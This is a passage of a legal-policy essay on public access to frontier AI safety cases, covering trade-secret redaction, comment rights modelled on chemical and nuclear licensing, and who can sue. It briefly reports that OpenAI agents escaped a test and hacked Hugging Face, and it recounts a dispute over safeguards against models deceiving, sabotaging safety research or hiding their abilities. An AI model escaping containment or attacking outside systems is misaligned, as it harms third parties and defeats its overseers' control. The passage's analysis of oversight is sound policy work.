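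Anyone can petition the EPA to disclose the name. The agency has 30 days to decide whether the company's reasons, if true, would justify withholding it. If so, the company has another 30 days to supply detailed evidence, and the agency then decides whether the claim is genuine. A petitioner who loses can go to court, and the company can face a fine for a frivolous claim. The petitioner does not need to know the secret, because the agency already holds it. People who suspect an unjustified redaction under SB 53 have no right to petition, and no official routinely holds the missing text.

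### The EU rule on emissions

EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that relates to emissions into the environment, so an EU institution can't withhold it to protect a company's commercial interests. The institution may still rely on the exception for investigations.

The EU General Court applied this rule to safety studies in *Hautala v EFSA* (2019). Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament had requested unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had relied on them in 2015 to conclude that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA released some of the data but withheld the descriptions of experimental methods and the discussions of results. It argued that the owners' commercial interests required secrecy and that the released data were enough for outsiders to check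 its work.

The court annulled EFSA's refusal to disclose the glyphosate studies. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release into the environment was certain, and the public had a right to understand its effects as well as the quantities released. Once the studies counted as information on emissions, EFSA could not weigh their owners' commercial interests against disclosure.

In the case about iBorderCtrl, an experimental border-control project, the court thought published results would be enough for public debate. Hautala and her colleagues, by contrast, did not have to prove that they needed the methods, because the EU legislature had already decided that the public interest outweighed commercial secrecy. It has made no such decision about AI evaluations.

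The EU has since gone further for food and pesticides. Since March 2021, EFSA has published, without waiting for a request, the studies that companies submit with their applications. Researchers therefore no longer have to find out that a study exists and then go to court to read it. Companies can claim confidentiality only for listed types of information, and must show that disclosure could cause significant harm.

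### Letting a court or regulator weigh the secret

The law can also limit secrecy without requiring automatic disclosure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The credit agency argued that a fuller explanation would reveal its trade secrets.

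The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand the decision from it. If the agency believed the explanation contained trade secrets, it had to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

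The customer's right concerned her own data, so someone worried that a model could help people make bioweapons could not use it to demand a safety case. But the procedure would suit safety documents. An independent decision-maker could compare the full text with the proposed redactions and release a less detailed explanation where the original was too revealing. The European Commission avoids this comparison when it relies on a general presumption of confidentiality, as it did with X's risk assessment.

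### Should AI laws let the public interest override trade secrets?

Hattingh proposes two changes to state AI laws. The more important is a rule that developers may not redact a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or the measures against them. Redactions for public safety or national security would still be possible. The other is a procedure for contesting redactions:

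1. The developer sends its redactions and reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the law.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

In September 2025, Hattingh criticized draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. His main criticism also applies to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted, because their shared redaction rule has no public-interest limit and gives the public no way to contest a claim made under it.

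The final laws give officials less access to the unredacted text than the bills Hattingh described. He wrote that attorneys general could request the full document in every state but California, but none of the three enacted laws gives officials that right. Illinois kept its annual audit but lets developers hire their own auditors. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle difficult trade secret claims, and that concern remains reasonable.

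Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose public-interest exceptions of this kind, which they expect to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They would instead involve third parties in AI transparency and develop forms of "public-interest stewardship", which presumably means independent bodies acting on the public's behalf.

Their concern about uncertainty is well founded. Under Hattingh's rule, a developer would have to decide what is "necessary to reasonably inform the public", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about nearly every test method. The rule might also cover too much, because Hattingh says that fully understanding a model's risks may sometimes require access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He suggests an explicit exception for weights, which would remove the most worrying case.

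Oregon's experience supports the charge of ineffectiveness. Drug manufacturers made 4,865 trade secret claims in the 1,112 reports they had filed by May 2020, and more than 10,500 by December 2023, according to the manufacturers' association. When Koh and Bea gave their opinions in August 2025, the state had not released any information that a company had called a trade secret. But Oregon had been defending its law since 2019 and had lost in the trial court, so officials may have been waiting to learn whether they would have to pay compensation. A right to petition, like the one for hazardous chemicals, would at least force officials to examine a claim.

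With independent review, the public learns the reviewer's conclusions but still can't check the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the METR researchers' review of its Risk Report, and an auditor in Illinois can't publish the unredacted text. Reviewers are most useful for passages that would be dangerous to publish.

Hattingh's rule would also change less than it appears to. It would restore none of the missing material in the invented system card, because the developer made its redactions for public safety and left out the other findings altogether. Hattingh acknowledges that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include and how to present it.

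A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the information that developers must publish, as Congress did for pesticides. Developers could redact the listed items only for security reasons. Hattingh's general rule and procedure would still be useful for newly invented test methods, which are hard to put on a list. A developer might object that it would have less reason to invent better tests if competitors could copy them, though the public would benefit from the copying.

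Hattingh also worries that today's generous redaction rules will make stricter ones harder to pass, because developers will come to expect secrecy. *Monsanto* gives him some support, because a developer could argue that the right to redact trade secrets under SB 53 resembles the protection Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. But California has not promised to keep the SB 53 right forever. If it announced a stricter rule only for models trained after a future date, developers would know about the rule before they invested in those models. They would then find it much harder to claim a reasonable expectation of secrecy than if the state demanded text they had already redacted.

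## Can the public comment on a safety case before release?

A right to comment on a safety document before a model's release would let people point out mistakes while the developer can still correct them. People who obtain the document after release can criticise it only when the model is already in use. In the invented biological planning test described earlier, a statistician who saw the draft could have objected that twenty people in each group were too few and that nobody had retested the repaired safeguards. The developer could then have enlarged the groups and retested the safeguards before release.

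No statute or code in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom gives the public a right to comment on the safety case for a particular frontier model before its release. People living near factories, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have had versions of this right for decades.

### What a right to comment consists of

A right to comment has five elements. Someone must tell the public that a decision is coming, show them the draft and the evidence behind it, and allow enough time for a reply. The decision-maker must then answer the comments, and must still be free to change the decision. If one is missing, the others lose much of their value. For example, people given thirty days to comment on a two-page summary could dispute the conclusion but not the test that led to it.

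All five appear in Article 15 of the European Union's Seveso III Directive, *Public consultation and participation in decision-making*, which covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals. When a company plans a new site, the authority must announce the project early, describe the decisions it could make, and say where and when people can send comments. It must also make available the main reports it has received. The public concerned can comment before the authority decides, and the authority must take their comments into account. It then publishes its decision, its reasons and an explanation of how it used the comments. The article requires "reasonable" time-frames but lets each country set the number of days.

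Environmental impact assessment follows the same pattern. In the EU, a developer who wants to build a motorway or a large power station writes an EIA report, and the public has at least 30 days to comment on it before the authority decides. The recitals of *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) link this right to the Aarhus Convention.

In the United States, federal rules long required agencies to publish a draft environmental impact statement, accept comments for at least 45 days and respond to them. The White House withdrew those rules in 2025, and several agencies have since made it optional to seek comments on drafts. A legislature that wanted a lasting right to comment on AI safety cases would do better to put it in a statute than to leave it to regulations.

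### Safety reports at chemical plants

A Seveso safety report is the closest of these documents to a safety case. Under *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances must show in the report that it has a policy for preventing major accidents and a management system to carry it out.

Anyone can ask to see the report. The authority can withhold parts of it, either at the operator's request or on its own initiative. The operator then supplies an amended version, which the authority must approve. This version must still give general information on the major-accident hazards and their potential effects on people and the environment. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer makes its own redactions, and no official routinely sees the redacted text.

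Britain's experience shows how hard it can be to separate safe passages from dangerous ones. In *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public*, Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues describe what happened under the previous directive, which already required public access. In November 2001, a few weeks after the attacks on the World Trade Center, the government ordered regulators to keep every safety report off the public registers, and the order was still in force more than a decade later. The European Commission then made clear that a blanket ban would be unacceptable once Seveso III took effect in June 2015, although regulators could still withhold information case by case.

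To prepare, the regulators wrote plain-language summaries, each six to eight pages long, of the reports for nine volunteer sites. The regulators' programme board decided the summaries contained too little information to replace the reports, so anyone who asked for a report would have to receive the full text or a redacted copy. On that reasoning, a developer's short summary of its risk assessment would not adequately replace a safety case.

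The team found a way to publish useful information about a dangerous subject. A technical map of a fictitious plant showed hazard zones whose shape revealed the two places where a major accident could start. In the public version, the outer boundary was redrawn to follow streets and houses, so residents could see whether they were at risk without the map showing an attacker where to strike. A developer could similarly publish a test's sample size, score and distance from the threshold but withhold the task.

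Public access has since become normal in the EU, at least formally. *Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024), which drew on meetings with inspectors from 25 countries, found that countries typically have a separate version of the safety report without confidential data. But Struckl and Wood doubt that the public understands information written by technical experts, and no law requires anyone to check whether this information is effective.

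The right to comment applies to new sites, significant modifications and certain developments nearby, but not to the safety report itself. A neighbour who finds a mistake in an existing plant's report can write to the authority, but Article 15 does not oblige the authority to answer. If lawmakers copied this rule for AI, they would have to decide which updates to a model count as significant modifications.

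### Hearings on nuclear licences

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, an outsider can go beyond commenting and become a party to the licensing case, present evidence and have a panel of administrative judges rule on it. The judges can reject the application or attach conditions to the licence.

To get a hearing under the NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, a person must have an interest that the case may affect and propose at least one admissible contention, meaning a specific objection to the application. A competitor's lost sales are not a sufficient interest, but in reactor cases the NRC has generally presumed that people who live within 50 miles have one.

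To have a contention admitted to a hearing, an objector must identify what is wrong with the application, support the claim with facts or expert opinion, and show that it concerns something the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide. A claim that the applicant's flood calculation relies on outdated rainfall records could succeed if backed by a hydrologist and a page reference, while a general claim that reactors are dangerous would fail. An objector also cannot use the hearing to challenge the NRC's regulations.

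An objector may need sensitive information to write a sufficiently specific contention. The NRC's rules let it order procedures for giving potential parties access to certain sensitive unclassified information. Under the order the commission has typically used, a potential objector has ten days after the hearing notice to request access, and must show a likely right to take part and a need for the information. Staff decide within another ten days. If they approve the request, the objector signs a non-disclosure undertaking or comes under a protective order, which forbids sharing or misusing the material. The objector then has 25 days to file contentions based on the material. Access to detailed security plans also requires a background check.

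A protective order lets an objector examine a confidential calculation and argue about it before the judges, but the neighbours still can't read it and the objector can't tell them what it contains. Access-to-information law lacks this kind of limited disclosure. In the EU, whatever the Commission releases to one applicant becomes available to everyone, so the Commission has to treat each applicant as a possible attacker or competitor.

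In the invented AI example, an objector with this kind of access could argue that the developer had not shown that its model stayed below the threshold, because the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.7 to 4.4. That objection is specific, supported by evidence and relevant to the developer's decision, so it would probably pass a test like the NRC's. The 50-mile presumption would be harder to adapt, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen could harm people anywhere. A legislature would have to admit objectors on some other ground, such as their expertise or an organisation's record in the field.

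### How releases of frontier models compare

The table compares the five elements with the rules for frontier models. The nuclear column describes practice before March 2026, when the NRC proposed changes to its timetable.

| Element | EIA report in the EU | New chemical site under Seveso III | US reactor licence | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Early public notice | Early public notice | Published notice of a chance to request a hearing | None required before the day of release |
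| Access to the draft | Full report, with limited exceptions | Main reports sent to the authority | Application, with some sensitive parts under protective order | None |
| Time to comment | At least 30 days | "Reasonable", set by each country | Usually 60 days to request a hearing | None |
| Duty to answer | Authority explains how it used the comments | Authority explains how it used the comments | Judges rule on each contention | None |
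| Decision that can still change | Development consent | Consent for the project | Licence | The developer's own decision to release |

California requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the day of release, but does not require advance notice or a comment period. New York and Illinois do not require a comment period either. In the EU, the public has no right to see even a summary of the Model Report before the model is on the market.

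The hardest element to supply is a decision by someone other than the developer. Environmental, chemical and nuclear regulators decide whether a project can go ahead, so the public has an independent body to persuade. Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before release, although the EU's AI Office can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. A legislature could require a permit, but that would be a large change just to allow public comment. It would be simpler to require the developer to publish a draft safety case, accept comments and answer them, but the developer would be judging objections to its own product, and a regulator would need the power to act if the answers were poor.

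### The channels that exist

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. A person who thinks a published risk assessment is wrong cannot use this process until an incident occurs, and even then California does not have to review the report.

The EU's AI Act has more channels, but none that reach the AI Office are used mainly by ordinary citizens. Article 89 gives downstream providers, companies that build a developer's model into their own products, the right to complain. A complaint must set out the facts, the provision they think the developer has broken, and their reasons. These companies know the model from daily use, but they depend on its developer, which may make them reluctant to complain.

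Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The office may then demand documents or evaluate the model. A researcher outside the panel could try to persuade its members to send an alert, but has no right to a response. Article 85 lets any person complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the act. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a national authority would probably have to refer such a complaint to the Commission.

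The public has had a chance to influence the general rules. Before the EU's code of practice was drafted, the Commission held a consultation that drew 427 submissions, according to a researcher's request on AsktheEU. The request also mentions approximately 354 feedback forms on the first draft and, on the third, 158 general forms and another 107 for one of the working groups. Participants saw each draft while it could still be changed. But they were commenting on what every Model Report should contain, and the consultation gave nobody a right to comment on a report once a developer had written one. It was also hard to find out afterwards who had influenced the text, because the Commission asked the researcher to narrow his request to 15 documents.

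In the United States, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October 2026. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies, and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This is again a consultation on policy. The force is also overseeing a voluntary accord that six large technology companies signed in September. The accord milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern internal controls, external auditors and board committees.

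Developers have sometimes asked the public for advice without being legally required to. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The principles concerned how a model should behave, not whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

The best study of such exercises, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), predates most of today's safety documents. It draws on interviews with nine people who worked in commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees generally thought participation could make AI more beneficial to society. They also said that it was expensive, scattered across separate teams and hard to do for a technology without a clear context of use, and that companies had no incentive to be open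 about it. The exercises gave participants no power over decisions. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems were, and practice may have changed since. But developers have little commercial reason to let outsiders delay a release, so a voluntary exercise is unlikely to become a right.

### The letter of September 2026

The US government's voluntary review gives officials access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, which would be long enough for a short public consultation. But the administration has not published the framework for the review, so Protect Democracy sued for it. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter.

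Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two technology policy groups, organised it. The other signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, and the progressive Center for American Progress. Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Consumer Federation of America and the Project On Government Oversight also signed. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that they are all advocacy groups with declared positions, and that they share a view about process. They can agree that the rules should be public even if they disagree about how much to regulate AI.

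In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argue that it must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They write that officials who see a model first may also have the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access to it. They add that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator, and that Congress needs the text while it considers its own AI laws.

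Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials had already presented the framework to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House on 4 August. Forlini added Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies", but Gold writes that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Both accounts can be true if a few small companies attended and most did not.

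According to 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*, which carries a CNN report, major AI companies worked closely with the White House on drafting both the June executive order and the framework. The largest developers may therefore have had a draft and a chance to change it, two of the elements that the public lacked.

Leaks hint at what other commenters might have said. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewers can then test nearly the same model the public will use, but the company has less time to fix what they find. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework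 lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) added that the framework has no standard for reporting incidents publicly.

Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, said that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks companies have to meet, according to a news article excerpted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry worried that unbriefed companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

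The letter did not ask for a right to comment on particular models. Publishing the framework would still help, because a critic who knew its criteria could argue that a given model failed them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework as of 10 September. The White House refused Protect Democracy's request for the text the following month.

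### Would comment rights do more harm than good?

The best-supported objection to comment rights is that they cause delay. A 2025 executive order requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to finish licensing cases within 12 to 18 months, and the NRC says its hearings have historically taken much longer. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so a hearing on one model could still be under way after customers have switched to its successor.

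In March 2026 the NRC proposed a faster procedure for contested hearings. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) reports that the commission estimates the changes would save industry, the public and the government a total of about $51.7 million over five years. That is roughly $10 million a year in an industry where one large reactor costs billions, though it covers only the savings from the changes, not the full cost of hearings. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the proposal would significantly alter the deadlines but leave the tests for admitting objectors materially unchanged. The NRC still calls contested hearings "integral" to its decisions.

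A written comment period would take much less time than a nuclear hearing. The EU's minimum comment period for an environmental impact assessment report is 30 days, and METR spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5. A month's delay would still reduce a developer's revenue, and it could lose its lead over a competitor in a country without the rule. Minor updates could be exempt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can put a licence amendment into effect before a hearing if the change involves no significant hazard, and the EU code of practice relaxes its publication requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Releasing a model while objections are pending would be riskier if the model is open, because its developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

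Security is a better reason to redact a safety case than to refuse all comments on it. The Next Web suggests that publishing a review framework could show adversaries what the government does and doesn't check, but says the government could publish the timetable, the reviewers and the criteria without publishing the tests. British regulators had found it extremely difficult to decide what to withhold from each chemical safety report, and the blanket order of 2001 meant they didn't have to make that decision for years. The later pilot suggests they could have published much more.

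Describing an unfixed weakness is less dangerous before release, when outsiders have no access to the model and the developer can still fix the problem. But the same method may work on models already in use, so the timing doesn't justify publishing the description. It would be better to let objectors read such passages under a protective order, provided that someone could vet them and punish leaks.

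Few people outside the companies can assess a safety case, and developers might have to answer thousands of comments that misunderstand it. Struckl and Wood's doubts about chemical safety information support this concern. But a comment procedure can succeed even if most people never use it, because one competent reader may be enough to find a serious error. The NRC's admissibility test filters out unsupported objections, but objectors have to find their own experts, and Congress has barred the commission from paying their costs. A similar test for AI would favour well-funded groups unless the state or the developers paid for independent experts.

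Those groups could also misuse the procedure. A competitor might file objections to slow a rival's release, or an industry association might send so many comments that others went unnoticed. The NRC reduces the first problem by not accepting a competitor's lost sales as grounds for taking part. A duty to answer arguments on their merits reduces the second, because the number of comments then matters less. Keeping the public out does not prevent capture either, since the companies that helped draft the White House framework are among those whose models it covers.

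## Who can go to court over a deficient safety document?

The public has no right to comment on a frontier safety document before a release, so a reader who finds a mistake in one can only contest it afterwards. To do that in court, she needs standing, which usually means the mistake affects her personally. She also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that lets someone like her sue over this kind of wrong. If she wants a judge to review a public body's action, the body must have made a decision with legal effect.

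Most people would lack at least one of these. In the United States, state attorneys general have the clearest right to sue. A campaign group is now testing how far California's consumer law lets private organisations sue too.

### Injury in US federal courts

The Supreme Court set out the federal standing test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A claimant must have a concrete injury of her own that has happened or is imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a favourable judgment must be likely to remedy it. Defenders of Wildlife had challenged a rule that exempted US-funded projects abroad from checks on endangered species. Two of its members had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return some day, but the Court held that such vague plans did not make their injury imminent.

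A person who fears that a badly tested model will help someone make a pathogen has a similar problem. The danger is much the same for everyone, nobody can say when the harm might occur, and it would happen only if a stranger misused the model. The person suing would also have to show that correcting the document would make them safer.

Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a suit that failed for lack of standing. Hunt, an AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he described risks to the islands' professional jobs and to Hawaiian culture and language. The court dismissed the suit in September 2025 but let him rewrite four of his five claims.

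Someone who proves that a company broke the law must also show that the violation caused them a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false flag. The other 6,332 had no concrete injury, even if the agency had mishandled their files in the same way.

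However, a lack of information can itself be an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Court gave the voters standing because a statute entitled the public to that information and having it would help them judge candidates. Congress had also created a cause of action by letting anyone aggrieved sue when the commission dismissed their complaint.

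Unlike those voters, a reader of an incomplete system card can't point to a federal statute that requires the developer to publish the missing passage. If she asks an agency for a record and it refuses, she can sue under the Freedom of Information Act without showing any other injury.

Companies can prove standing much more easily. xAI could challenge California's training-data law because the law applied to it directly. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and 28 scholars and organisations filed a brief in support of the law during the appeal.

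### Why there may be no decision to review

Federal judges review agency actions mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act lets people sue an agency that has harmed them, but normally only once the agency has taken final action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the result either determines someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences.

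A developer is not an agency, so its decision to release a model based on a poor safety case falls outside the act. The federal government's voluntary review does involve agencies, but it may still produce nothing a court can examine. Suppose officials test a model for 30 days and tell the developer they have no concerns. The developer needs no permission to release the model, so the officials' opinion changes nobody's legal position.

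A federal appeals court took this view of an official risk assessment in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002). The Environmental Protection Agency had classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen, and tobacco companies sued over the science behind its report. The court refused to review the report because it imposed no duties on anyone, even though it might persuade others to restrict smoking.

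A claimant would have a better argument if officials made the AI review compulsory in practice, for example by punishing a company that ignored their advice. Even then, another statute might prevent a challenge. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions. If the export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 rested on that law, a claimant would have had to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

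### Who enforces the state AI laws

California's SB 53 places duties on developers themselves, so a court can enforce it without first finding a government decision to review. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
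- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while the bill was pending, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) concludes that the act gives private people no right to sue over a breach.

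Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks are an exception, but only if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. They can then sue over the retaliation and recover legal fees, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Amendments to the bill removed this protection for contractors. An employee's lawsuit could still bring safety records into court, because she might need them to show that she had good reason for her report.

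New York and Illinois also rely on their attorneys general. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, a reader who spots a breach can report it to the Attorney General but can't compel an investigation.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework, which the law now requires it to follow. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk.

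According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the system card published with the model, which said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it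 had no definitive way to measure it.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the framework with the system card.

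The Midas Project has the stronger argument about the wording if the framework itself contains no autonomy condition. Adding a condition in a system card would not clearly satisfy SB 53's rule on publishing material changes to a framework. The factual dispute is harder for outsiders to settle because the evidence includes internal judgments that OpenAI has not fully published.

OpenAI might also argue that it acted in good faith. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith mistakes from its ban on misleading statements, but its separate penalty provision for breaking a framework has no such exemption. A judge who rejected OpenAI's reading could therefore find a violation without finding that anyone had lied, and could set a smaller penalty because the company acted in good faith.

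The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but that suit concerned agents that escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Can private groups use California's consumer law?

California's Unfair Competition Law may let private plaintiffs sue without relying on the Attorney General. It forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that law.

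A claimant could argue that the words "brought only by the Attorney General" in SB 53 restrict only who can collect its penalties, and that the claimant can still ask a court to order the developer to publish a proper document. A developer would answer that legislators meant only the Attorney General to enforce the act. Both readings are plausible, and no court appears to have chosen between them.

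The claimant must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim might qualify, but someone who is only worried about the model would not. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines an unfair competition claim with product liability and negligence claims, which don't depend on SB 53.

Organisations can establish standing more easily than individuals in California's courts. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation loses money when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the staff aren't just preparing the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't create standing by spending money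 on research and advocacy against the defendant's actions.

LASST relied on the more generous state rule when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reported that the group had not, to its knowledge, suffered such an attack itself. After Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody should.

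LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). It wants an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and change how the company develops AI. It also cites a 2026 law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

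Like LASST, a group contesting a system card would have to prove a loss. A ruling for LASST would show whether time spent explaining an AI incident counts as one, but it would not decide whether private groups can enforce SB 53.

### Lawsuits and demands by the states

A state attorney general can sue over deceptive business practices without showing the personal injury that a private claimant needs. Florida's attorney general did so on 1 June 2026, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as the first such state lawsuit against them. In the complaint, the attorney general relies on his power to enforce Florida's consumer law in the public interest. He disclaims any federal claim, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

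Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan killings and encouraged suicide among vulnerable users. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

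The counts on deception and misrepresentation matter most for safety documents. They treat a company's public statements about safety as claims to consumers, so a false sentence in a system card could support a similar case. OpenAI could object that hardly any customers read system cards, unlike the advertisements and social media posts that Florida relies on heavily. Such lawsuits might encourage developers to write vaguer cards, though SB 53 limits how vague they can be by requiring a summary.

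States can also demand documents by subpoena, and a court can order a company to comply. On 12 June, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general covering subjects that included advertising, health data, deep learning models and company policies. Lyn (2026) reported this in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, citing a Wall Street Journal article.

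The letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent to Altman on 3 August was less forceful. After the Hugging Face attack, they asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including its procedures for safe testing and any internal complaints about safeguards. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. They did not ask OpenAI to hand over any documents, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presented the letter as a demand for transparency. They did warn that a court could impose sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve evidence and a lawsuit followed.

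California's Department of Justice went further, opening a formal investigation into the attack in September and serving a subpoena around the end of that month. It also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

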